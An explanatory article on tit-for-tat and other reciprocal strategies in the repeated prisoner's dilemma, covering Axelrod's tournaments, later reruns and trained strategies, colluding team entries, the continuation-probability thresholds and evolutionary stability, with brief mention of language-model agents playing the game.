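# Tit-for-tat and other reciprocal strategies in repeated games between artificial agents

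## What is tit-for-tat, and in what game is it played?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) is a strategy for a game that the same two players play repeatedly. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. TFT became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments between computer programs. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto entered TFT in both, and it won both times (Axelrod, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, 1984). TFT has since become the standard model of how self-interested parties can keep cooperating without an authority to enforce cooperation.

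The players in those tournaments were computer programs. Artificial players now also include agents that learn their behaviour by trial and error and agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Whether reciprocity works between such agents depends on the game's payoffs, whether any player knows when the game will end, and what each player can remember, none of which is covered in the one-sentence description of TFT.

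### The prisoner's dilemma

The game is nearly always the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025), the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. Keeping silent is called cooperation, meaning cooperation with the accomplice, and confessing is called defection.

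Four payoffs define the game. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects on a cooperator. R is the reward each gets for mutual cooperation, P the punishment each gets for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Axelrod used 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and most later work has kept his numbers. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
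|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Other payoffs work if they meet two conditions. The first, T > R > P > S, creates the dilemma. The second, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game repeats. It prevents the players from escaping the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. With the standard payoffs, two players who alternate this way earn 25 points each over ten rounds, while steady cooperation earns them 30 each.

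In a single round, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A player can see this without knowing anything about the other's character or reasoning. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 points by switching to defection. If only one player defects, the other gains 1 point by defecting too. From mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 1 point to 0. Two players who each make the better choice for themselves therefore earn 1 point each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

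### Why a known last round is a problem

Repeating the game is not enough by itself to make players cooperate, even though a player who defects in one round may be punished in the next. Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no later round to consider, so both defect, just as they would in a single-round game. In round nine, both can foresee that nothing they do will change what happens in round ten, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, works even if the players don't know the exact length of the game, as long as both know of some round beyond which it cannot go.

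The logic is valid, but it requires far stronger assumptions than the single-round argument does. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. They must also stay certain despite contrary evidence. After eight rounds of unbroken cooperation, for example, each must still expect the other to defect in the ninth.

The unravelling depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose a player faces a TFT partner for ten rounds and knows the length. Cooperating nine times and defecting once at the end earns 27 + 5 = 32 points. Defecting in the last two rounds earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, because the partner defects in return in round ten. Defecting throughout earns 14. Against TFT, then, the unravelling stops after one step, and it goes further only if the partner also reasons backward from the last round. David Kreps and colleagues proved a version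 of this point in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the players give some probability to the other having adopted TFT, the finite game has equilibria in which both defect only in rounds close to the last.

Actual behaviour doesn't follow the induction closely either. People play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, paired five models (all since superseded) in every combination and told them that the game would last ten rounds. Four of the models cooperated to the end. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and never earlier, which is the best reply to a TFT partner. The other four missed something simpler than backward induction, since defection in a final round scores more whatever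 one believes about the partner.

### An uncertain end

The usual way around the problem is not to fix the number of rounds in advance. After each round, there is a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability, that another follows. The expected length of the game is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or ten rounds if δ is 0.9 and a hundred if δ is 0.99. Some authors, including Pal and colleagues, state the probability of stopping, 1 − δ, instead. If δ is 0, the game is a single round again.

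Players now never know whether a round is the last. With δ = 0.9, a player in round one can expect nine further rounds, and so can a player in round fifty. Backward induction can't be used because it needs a known final round to start from. Axelrod (2000) calls the prospect of further rounds "the shadow of the future" and treats it as the basis for cooperation even among egoists. Before the tournaments, John Nash had already distinguished games of fixed length from games of indefinite length in his comments on a draft of Flood's report. He also saw that a chance of stopping works like an interest rate on later payoffs, and that cooperating until the first betrayal and never again is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

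A constant δ is a slightly odd idealisation, because it implies a tiny chance that a shopkeeper and a customer will still be trading in a thousand years. If δ instead shrinks over time, and both players know the schedule from the outset, they can work out the round at which the expected future becomes too short to deter defection, and cooperation unravels from that round. It seems more realistic to suppose that neither player can identify that round, let alone know that the other has identified it.

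Leaving the end of the game open removes one argument against cooperation but does not by itself produce it. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every value of δ, because cooperating with a partner who never cooperates only loses a point. How large δ must be for TFT to withstand a defector depends on the payoffs.

### Strategies as rules

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that assigns a move to every possible history of play, including the empty history before round one. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a strategy for a ten-round game must specify a move for each of 349,525 histories, which makes the number of possible strategies very large. *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament*, part of the manual for the Axelrod software library of strategies, gives a typical example: cooperate until the other player defects three times in a row, then defect for ever.

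Much of the theory concerns a much smaller family, the memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities define each one: how likely the player is to cooperate in the first round, and how likely it is to cooperate when the last round ended in CC, CD, DC or DD. The player's own move comes first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected. If all five probabilities are 0 or 1, the strategy is deterministic.

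| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copy the other player's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | 1 | 1 | g | 1 | g | As TFT, but answer a defection with cooperation with probability g |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for ever |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat the last move after earning T or R, switch after P or S |
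| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Defect only after cooperating with a defector |
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always cooperate |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always defect |

Grim trigger belongs here because it needs only the moves from the previous round, even though it keeps punishing old defections. Once it has defected, the previous round always includes its own defection, which is enough to keep it defecting.

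Forgiver and TFT differ only in that Forgiver cooperates after mutual defection, while TFT defects again. This lowers Forgiver's score against defectors. Against ALLD, both Forgiver and WSLS cooperate in every second round, so over ten rounds each earns 5 points while ALLD earns 30.

Six of the seven strategies cooperate in the first round and keep cooperating after mutual cooperation. If any two of these six play each other without mistakes, they cooperate in every round, so an observer cannot tell them apart and learns very little about how either would respond to a defection. This is why Pal and colleagues presented each of the five situations to their language models separately, fifty times each, instead of inferring the rule from games.

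Tit-for-two-tats, a well-known relative of TFT, doesn't fit in the table because it needs two rounds of memory. It defects only when the other player has defected in both of the last two rounds. Specifying a general rule with that much memory takes 21 numbers: one for the first round, four for the second, and one set of sixteen for all later rounds.

### Ten rounds, worked through

In a ten-round game, two tit-for-tat (TFT) players cooperate in every round and earn 30 points each. Two players that always defect (ALLD) earn 10 each. When TFT meets ALLD, TFT cooperates in the first round and gets nothing, while ALLD gets 5. Both defect in the remaining nine rounds for 1 point each per round, so TFT loses 9 to 14.

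TFT can never outscore its opponent in a match. Players who make the same move in a round score the same, and a player who defects alone scores 5 points more than the other. Each TFT defection copies one the opponent made in the previous round, so TFT defects exactly as many times in the whole match as the opponent does before the last round. The final scores are therefore level unless the opponent defects in the last round, in which case TFT loses by 5 points, the most it can ever lose by.

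A tournament, however, ranks players by total points rather than by matches won. If two TFT players and one ALLD player all play one another for ten rounds, each TFT player earns 30 points against the other TFT player and 9 against ALLD, for a total of 39. ALLD beats both opponents but totals only 28, because its defections prevent the mutual cooperation that would have earned it more points.

The result depends on who else is playing. A single TFT player among two defectors earns 18 points to their 24 each, since it has nobody to cooperate with. If there are two TFT players, each outscores every defector until the group has twelve defectors, when all players score 138. TFT does well when it meets other players willing to cooperate, and it limits its losses to the rest.

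### What an artificial agent needs in order to reciprocate

Axelrod assumed that a player can recognise the other player and remember their past interactions. Reciprocity also requires an expectation of meeting again, because otherwise a defection has no later consequences for the defector. People usually have all three already, but someone has to supply them to an artificial agent, and who does so depends on the kind of agent.

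A fixed program follows a rule that its author wrote in advance and that does not change during play. In a tournament, the software that runs the match pairs two programs and gives each the record of past moves, so the programs don't need their own way to recognize opponents or remember moves. The author is the one who expects further rounds, and has a reason to submit TFT if matches are long and ALLD if they last one round. Outside tournaments, the author has to build in more of the recognition and memory. In the file-sharing system BitTorrent, for example, each participant's software tracks which of its connections are sending it data and gives its limited upload capacity to those. It also occasionally opens a slot to a participant chosen at random, which serves the same purpose as TFT's cooperative first move.

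An agent that learns by trial and error adjusts its behaviour according to the points it earns. It can become reciprocal only if its input includes what its partner did last. Otherwise it can learn only how often to cooperate. It must also give weight to later rewards. Its designer sets that weight with a discount factor, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, works mathematically much like a continuation probability. If the factor is zero, the agent in effect plays a series of one-round games, however long the match. If its partners change and it cannot tell them apart, it will punish one partner for what another did.

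When a large language model chooses an agent's moves, nearly everything depends on the prompt, the text that the model receives. Pal and colleagues note that a model reached through a developer's interface, unlike one in a chat window, keeps no record of earlier exchanges. If the prompt reports only the previous round, the agent can be memory-one at most. In their ten-round games, the prompt listed every move so far. It also told the model to expect further meetings, for instance by saying that the interaction runs "over several rounds", but only the phrase "the other agent" indicated that the partner was the same as before. Some experimenters instead have the model write out a whole strategy and then turn it into code. A fixed program, whose strategy the model wrote, then plays the game.

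## What did Axelrod's tournaments show, and how far do the results hold?

Axelrod began the tournaments because he thought research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma had not shown people how to play it well. In 1979 he invited people who had published on the game to send in programs. He presented the results as a "primer" for players in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). TFT's reputation rests largely on that tournament and the second one. Other researchers have since rerun the second tournament, rescored the first, and entered the old programs in much larger tournaments.

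### Two tournaments, one winner

Fourteen programs entered Axelrod's first tournament. Each played a 200-round match against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against RANDOM, which cooperates half the time by chance. The entrants knew the length of the matches in advance. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. He ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance, according to Tesfatsion (2003), in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*. TFT, the simplest of the fourteen, came first with an average of 504 points per match. Two programs that cooperate throughout a match earn 600 points each.

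Eight of the programs were "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that never defects first, and they took the top eight places. Their average scores ranged from 472 to 504, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. The nice programs did well mainly because both sides scored about 600 whenever two of them met. Axelrod stretched his definition slightly to include two entries that defected in rounds 199 and 200, when almost no time was left for retaliation.

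*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes Axelrod's second tournament. He gave entrants the results of the first and his analysis of them, and received 62 programs, some from readers of hobbyist computer magazines. This time the matches had no known last round. The rules gave every round a 0.346% chance of being the last, so δ was about 0.9965 and the median match should have lasted about 200 rounds. But Axelrod drew five match lengths once, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Anatol Rapoport submitted TFT again, and it won even though entrants knew it had won the first tournament.

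In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod attributed this success to TFT's being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". TFT is nice in that it never defects first. It retaliates at once, so an opponent that keeps defecting soon stops gaining from it. It also forgives, so mutual defection can end as soon as the opponent cooperates again. Its rule is clear, and an opponent that can work it out can also see that cooperation is the best response.

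In the first tournament, forgiveness helped TFT score far higher than grim trigger against Leslie Downing's program, which tried to estimate how its opponent reacted to cooperation and to defection. Downing's program opened with two defections. TFT cooperated in the first round and defected in the second and third, after which both programs cooperated for the remaining 197 rounds and scored 597 each. Grim trigger, entered by James Friedman, defected in every round after the first and scored 207 against the same opponent.

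### When successful entries multiply

A program can win a tournament by exploiting weak entries that nobody would go on using. Axelrod checked for this by running what he called an ecological simulation, starting with the entries from the second tournament. A program with a high average score made up a larger share of the next generation, and each program then met the others in proportion to their new shares. The simulation did not introduce any new strategies.

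For example, if TFT, ALLC and ALLD each make up a third of a population and play ten-round matches, TFT averages 23 points per match and ALLC 20. ALLD averages 24.7 because it takes 50 points from every match with ALLC, so its share grows at first. By the fourth generation, ALLC's share has fallen from 33% to 23%. With fewer ALLC players to exploit, ALLD now averages 20.6 points to TFT's 21.5. ALLD's share peaks at about 41% in the fifth generation and then falls towards zero.

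Paul Harrington's program was the only entry in the second tournament's top fifteen that wasn't nice. In Axelrod's simulation, it grew at first by exploiting weaker programs, then collapsed once they had nearly disappeared. TFT had the largest share of the population after a thousand generations and was still growing.

### Rerunning the original programs

The code for the first tournament is lost, so nobody can rerun it, but the Fortran entries for the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them working on modern computers with minimal changes and ran the tournament 25,000 times. They used Axelrod's match lengths of 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds, plus one of 156 that his article omits but that can be inferred from the average match length it gives. TFT won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry,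 third in 1980, won about 31%, and seven other programs won the rest.

The runs differ only because some of the programs make random choices, so Axelrod's single tournament had more than a one-in-three chance of producing a different winner. Borufsen's program mostly plays like TFT, but it can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile, and switches to defecting if so. If Borufsen's program had won in 1980, Axelrod could still have recommended being nice, retaliating and forgiving, but it would have been harder for him to recommend simplicity.

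Most entries finished within three places of their original rank. The large exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. It cooperates for ten rounds and plays TFT for fifteen. After that, it defects only if the opponent has just defected and has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and even then only with a probability that is lower for more cooperative opponents. Knight and colleagues found that the program never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves between matches, which made new opponents look more cooperative than they were. They fixed the bug before their runs, but they could not tell whether it had affected the 1980 result, since it would have done no harm if Axelrod ran each match separately. The program also fell when they rebuilt it from Axelrod's written description, so its original second place remains unexplained.

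In the rerun, the programs cooperated on an average of 75% of their moves. Their authors knew that TFT had won, and many wrote something that resembled it or cooperated well with it. To test how much TFT depended on this, Knight and colleagues added strategies from the Axelrod software library. They took 209 that had not been in the original field and tried every group of one, two, three or four, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. TFT still won most of them, taking 85% of those with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. The 85% probably exceeds the earlier 63% because these scores average over 250 repetitions, which reduces the effect of luck.

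Noise did displace TFT: when each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, average cooperation fell to 65%. TFT retaliates against accidental defections as it does against deliberate ones, and it finished behind Borufsen's entry, which came tenth. The winner cooperated on 61% of its moves, compared with TFT's 70%. Knight and colleagues concede that this test is not entirely fair, since many entrants would have written different programs if the rules had included noise.

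TFT also failed to win in a much larger field. In a tournament without noise between all 272 strategies, the original 63 and the 209 from the library, the highest-placed original was Borufsen's entry, which came sixteenth.

### Format, scoring and the kingmakers

Changing Axelrod's format, scoring rule or payoffs can also change the winner. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol, who submitted TFT), Seale and Colman (2015) reused the match scores from the first tournament. They divided the fifteen programs, including RANDOM, into three groups of five and sent the top scorer of each group to a final. They repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. TFT reached the final more often than any other program, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. The entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, second in the original ranking, won 30%, and the entry originally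 ranked sixth won 25%.

This result is weaker evidence against TFT than it looks. The two programs that overtook it were the ones that defected in rounds 199 and 200. Against TFT, defecting in those rounds earns 594 + 5 + 1 = 600 points, the same as full cooperation, but leaves TFT with 595. In a final against two other nice programs, where each finalist also plays its own copy, the late defector scores 1,796 points and the other two score 1,795 each. The two-stage format turns this one-point advantage, which depends on knowing the last round, into a large difference in tournaments won. Axelrod's second tournament had already removed the advantage by not letting programs know which round would be last.

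The first tournament's dependence on a few entrants is harder to explain away. The nice programs scored almost the same against one another, so their order had to come from their matches with the rest. Axelrod himself noticed that two programs, Downing's and one by James Graaskamp, largely settled it, and he called them "kingmakers". The match scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint make it possible to work out what would have happened without them:

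| Nice program | Average per match | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Average without those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 504 | 597 | 597 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 | 515 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 | 504 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 | 511 |
| Friedman (grim trigger) | 473 | 307 | 207 | 507 |
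| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 | 506 |

TFT's win, and the fame that followed, depended on Downing and Graaskamp entering the tournament. Without their programs, TFT would have come eighth. It won because it earned 597 points against each one, while most other nice programs scored poorly against them. This fits Axelrod's explanation, since TFT got those points by retaliating briefly and then forgiving.

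Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won instead of by points. TFT came last with no wins, because it can never outscore an opponent. Scott Feld's program came first with twelve wins, although it was eleventh on points. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated in Axelrod's tournament (−0.10) but negatively correlated in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs (−0.45), where programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

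Ranking programs by wins, as sports leagues do, would change the game. A player who only wants to finish ahead of its opponent should always defect, so there would be no dilemma. Points better measure how well a strategy serves its player, which is what Axelrod wanted to know. Rapoport and colleagues raise a stronger objection to ranking by points, which is that a program's rank then depends partly on matches between other programs.

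They also point out that Axelrod never justified his payoffs. They suggest that TFT might lose if T, R, P and S were 200, 1, −1 and −200, because a player exploited once would then lose as many points as it earns in 200 rounds of mutual cooperation. They did not run that tournament, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

Axelrod has a reasonable defence against most of these criticisms. He wrote from the start that a strategy's success depends on the strategies it meets. His second tournament was a real test of the first result, because the people who wrote the new programs had studied TFT's victory. He also found five entries that represented the whole field well, since a program's scores against them accounted for 98% of the variation in overall scores (96% in Knight and colleagues' rerun). To check how much the second result depended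 on the mix of entrants, he recalculated the tournament six times, each time making a different kind of opponent much more common. TFT won five of these and came second in the other. The advantage of being nice also holds in the two-stage re-analysis, where nice programs won 99.7% of the tournaments.

### Larger fields and trained strategies

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, played 176 strategies from the Axelrod library against one another in 200-round matches and repeated the tournament 50,000 times. TFT never won. The top eleven strategies were all trained by an algorithm rather than written by hand. For each, the researchers chose a general form, such as a lookup table or a small neural network, and the algorithm searched for the settings that scored best against a large set of opponents.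 It typically started with forty candidates, kept the best ten, made new candidates by altering and recombining them, and repeated this for 500 generations.

The best of these strategies chooses each move from a 64-entry table, based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. The strategy averaged 2.955 points per round, just short of the 3 it would earn if both players always cooperated. Like TFT, the top strategies never defect first, and they cooperate fully with other strong strategies. They outscore TFT by exploiting weak ones.

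One of the trained strategies, which came tenth, is memory-one and so is easy to compare with TFT. It cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 0.52 after CD, 0 after DC and 0.12 after DD. When it cooperates and its opponent defects, it cooperates again about half the time, while TFT always retaliates. But after defecting against a cooperator it always defects again, whereas TFT would return to cooperation. It therefore keeps exploiting an opponent that never retaliates. When Harper and colleagues allowed only deterministic memory-one rules, training produced grim trigger.

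The trained strategies had a clear advantage because they had practised against much of the field they later faced. But this doesn't fully explain their success, since they still took eleven of the top sixteen places in Knight and colleagues' tournament of 272 strategies, which added Axelrod's original entries to the library.

Harper and colleagues also counted match wins. ALLD won about 162 of its 175 matches, while the top scorer won about 48. None of the fifteen strategies with the most points was among the fifteen with the most wins. With 5% noise, DBS, a hand-written strategy designed for noisy games, led the field and won 75% of the tournaments. Two strategies trained with noise usually came next, and DBS took about six times as long to run as one of them.

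### What winning strategies have in common

One way to address results that depend so much on the field is to test many fields. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew about 11,400 random groups of 3 to 195 strategies from the library. Each group played four tournaments: one with a fixed length, one with noise, one with a random ending, and one with both noise and a random ending. No strategy did well in all four types.

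The winners did share some traits, which Glynatsi and colleagues turned into five pieces of advice. Two of them keep most of what Axelrod recommended. Players should be nice, at least when matches are long or free of noise, and should reciprocate, retaliating more in short matches and being more generous in noisy ones. Two others contradict Axelrod's advice not to be envious or too clever. Many of the winners were complicated, and many were a little envious, in that they exploited opponents that allowed it.

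The remaining advice, to adapt to the field, helps explain TFT's early success. In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant. TFT gets close to that average automatically because it copies each opponent, and so cooperates about as often as that opponent does. Tit-for-two-tats tolerates more defections and so cooperates too much. Winners' cooperation rates matched the average least closely in tournaments that combined noise with a random ending, where more cooperative strategies tended to rank lower.

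The evidence on forgiveness is less clear. Winners typically cooperated about half the time after an opponent had exploited them, far more often than TFT does. But across all entrants, strategies that cooperated more often after being exploited tended to rank worse in all four types of tournament. Both can be true if the library contains many strategies that forgive far too much. These correlations come from one collection of strategies that researchers and volunteers happened to contribute, so a designer can't be sure that copying one trait of the winners will improve a program.

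Last-round defection, a tactic from Axelrod's first tournament, also reappeared. Two strategies that use the match length to defect in the last two rounds came fourteenth and fifteenth overall in the fixed-length tournaments. Neither made the top fifteen when the ending was random.

### Entries that served each other

Axelrod allowed one program per entrant and ranked the programs on the assumption that each was trying to earn points for itself. The organisers of a twentieth-anniversary tournament in 2004 added noise and invited researchers to submit as many programs as they liked. A group at the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs each, about half of the 223 in the tournament. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how the teams worked.

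The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each one opened with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that served as a password. Because noise could change some of these moves, the group used an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message, so that a program could recognise a teammate even if one of seven moves went wrong. When an ordinary member recognised its team's leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 points per round and the member none. Ordinary members defected against everyone outside the team, which lowered the scores of the leader's rivals.

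The winning leader played TFT against outsiders and scored 13% more than the best program from any other entrant. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy", which is true of the team but not of the leader's strategy against outsiders. In the group's own trials, with eighteen other strategies and one move in ten going wrong, a leader with four helpers averaged 2.57 points per round, compared with 2.10 for an ordinary TFT program. Without the helpers, the leader's program would have had no advantage over ordinary TFT.

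In those trials, the helpers ranked directly below their leader because they could cooperate reliably with one another, while other programs lost points retaliating against accidents. As a result, the team won every trial in which the program with the lowest running total dropped out after each round-robin, as long as it had two or more helpers.

When the organisers repeated the event in 2005, they limited each institution to twenty programs, and many more researchers entered teams of programs. In the tournament without noise, members of three different teams took three of the top four places. Southampton again won the tournament with noise, this time by 5%, with a leader that still played tit-for-tat against programs outside its team.

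## When does tit-for-tat hold up against a defector?

TFT's tournament results depended heavily on the other entrants. But if neither player makes mistakes and both have the same payoffs, only those payoffs and δ determine whether a player who knows its partner uses TFT can earn more by defecting than by cooperating.

### Two thresholds for δ

TFT's next move depends only on the other player's last move, so that player always faces a TFT that is about to either cooperate or defect. Since δ is constant, the player faces the same problem each time one of these two situations recurs, and a move that is best once is best every time. That leaves three plans to compare: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate by defecting when TFT is about to cooperate and cooperating when TFT is about to defect.

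Later rounds count for less because the game may end before they arrive. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. Steady cooperation therefore earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Steady defection earns T once and P from then on, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

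With the standard payoffs this threshold is 2/4, or 1/2.

A player who alternates earns T, S, T, S and so on. Over each pair of rounds it gets T + δS, where a cooperator would get R + δR. Cooperation does at least as well if

R + δR ≥ T + δS, that is, if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

TFT is a best reply to itself only if neither steady defection nor alternating between defection and cooperation earns more against it than steady cooperation. With the standard payoffs, this requires a δ of at least 2/3, which means the game must last at least three rounds on average. At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation with TFT earns 7.5 points and steady defection earns 6.5, but alternation earns 7.8.

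The matches in Axelrod's second tournament were far longer than the required three rounds, but other payoffs can require longer matches. With the payoffs of 200, 1, −1 and −200 that Rapoport and colleagues suggested as an alternative, both thresholds rise to 199/201, and matches must average just over 100 rounds.

Grim trigger needs only δ ≥ 1/2. A player who has defected against it once can do no better than to keep defecting, so there is no advantage in alternating between defection and cooperation. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a general formula for permanent punishment, which requires δ to be at least M/(M + m), where M is the most a player can gain in one round by deviating and m is the least the player then loses in each later round. Here both are 2 points, which gives the threshold of 1/2. Despite its lower threshold, grim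 trigger does worse than TFT in matches like the one against Downing's program, where TFT recovered from an early defection and grim trigger did not.

### How TFT can enter a population of defectors

Since universal defection is also an equilibrium, cooperation needs some way to get started. The table gives the expected points for each row's strategy against each column's strategy when δ is 0.9. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then, like TFT, copies the other player's previous move.

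| | TFT | ALLD | ALLC | Tit-for-two-tats | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| ALLD | 14 | 10 | 50 | 17.6 | 10 |
| ALLC | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 8.1 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 26.3 | 10 | 32 | 32 | 10 |

ALLD exploits TFT only in the first round, so TFT scores 9 points against it, where another defector would score 10. The difference is P − S, or one point, however long the game lasts. This is still enough to keep a lone TFT player from spreading among defectors, because it earns 9 points per match while everyone else earns 10.

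Axelrod's solution was for TFT players to arrive in a cluster. Suppose they are rare in the whole population but meet each other in a fraction p of their matches, perhaps because they live close together. They then average 30p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 21p. The defectors hardly ever meet a TFT player and average 10. TFT does better if p is above 1/21, a little under 5%. In general, with the standard payoffs, p must exceed (1 − δ)/(3 − δ), which is 1/7 at δ = 2/3 and 1/201 at δ = 0.99.

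Clustering doesn't help defectors in the same way. ALLD players who enter a TFT population earn 14 points against TFT and 10 against each other, while TFT players earn 30 against each other, so the defectors do even worse if they mostly play one another.

If players meet at random, rare TFT players rarely meet each other, and TFT outscores ALLD only once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population. In a small population it can reach that share by luck. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* shows that selection can favour a single reciprocator's takeover of a population of defectors, even without clustering. This means only that TFT takes over more often than a newcomer whose strategy makes no difference to its score, which in a population of 100 takes over 1% of the time. When payoffs affect reproduction only weakly and the population is large, selection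 favours TFT if the share it needs to outscore ALLD is below one third. With the standard payoffs, this requires δ > 2/3.

### Would a player want to retaliate?

TFT deters defection because a defector expects retaliation. Game theorists usually use subgame perfection to test whether such a threat is credible, meaning that the injured player would want to carry it out. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define subgame perfection in *Discounted Repeated Games* as a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the players' strategies would never produce.

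Suppose two players are using TFT, and one of them defects once and then returns to TFT. If the other retaliates, as TFT requires, the two take turns defecting, and the injured player earns T, S, T, S and so on, which comes to 26.3 points at δ = 0.9. If it cooperates instead, both cooperate from then on and it earns 30. Retaliation is worth carrying out only if T + δS ≥ R + δR. This is the condition for deterring alternation with the inequality reversed, because retaliating produces the same payoffs as alternating. TFT's threat deters defection only when δ is at least 2/3 and is worth carrying out only when δ is at most 2/3, so both conditions hold only at exactly 2/3.

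Even at that value of δ, TFT is not subgame perfect, because it fails after both players have defected. TFT then has them defect forever and earn P each round. A player who instead cooperated once and then returned to TFT would alternate between earning S and T, starting with S. Continued defection is at least as good only if δ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1/4 with the standard payoffs. Since δ cannot be both 2/3 and at most 1/4, TFT is never subgame perfect in Axelrod's game. With other payoffs, it can be subgame perfect only if T + S = R + P, and then only at one value of δ. If T were 4 instead of 5, for example, that value would be 1/3.

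Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the exact conditions for TFT. They found the same sensitivity to δ in all nontrivial equilibria between reactive strategies, and thought this ruled them out as reasonable solutions. Grim trigger avoids the problem because, after a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, so neither gains by cooperating, whatever the value of δ. It is therefore subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 1/2. It also passes the stricter test in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025), which requires the same strategies to remain credible at all sufficiently high values of δ. That test suits players who know that the game will probably be long but not exactly how long.

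This objection matters less for a fixed program, which retaliates whether or not retaliation pays, so an opponent that knows its strategy has every reason to cooperate. It matters more for a player who can reconsider after being exploited. It also matters for the program's author, who could earn more in some matches by submitting a more forgiving program.

### Harmless newcomers

The standard test of whether a strategy can last in an evolving population is whether it is an evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) gives two conditions. First, no rare newcomer may earn more against the established strategy than that strategy earns against itself. Second, if a newcomer earns the same amount, the established strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against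 its own copies.

Tit-for-tat (TFT) meets the first condition when δ is at least 2/3 but fails the second because of ALLC, the strategy that always cooperates. Among TFT players, ALLC behaves as TFT does and earns the same 30 points, so its share of the population can drift up or down by chance.

TFT and ALLC differ once a defector arrives, because ALLD earns 14 points against TFT and 50 against ALLC. If ALLC makes up a share c of the population, a rare defector averages 14 + 36c, which exceeds everyone else's 30 once c is above 4/9. Longer games give little extra protection, since this threshold rises only to one half as δ approaches 1. Once ALLD begins to spread, it grows only for a while if plenty of TFT players remain, as in the example that began with equal thirds, but it takes over if few are left.

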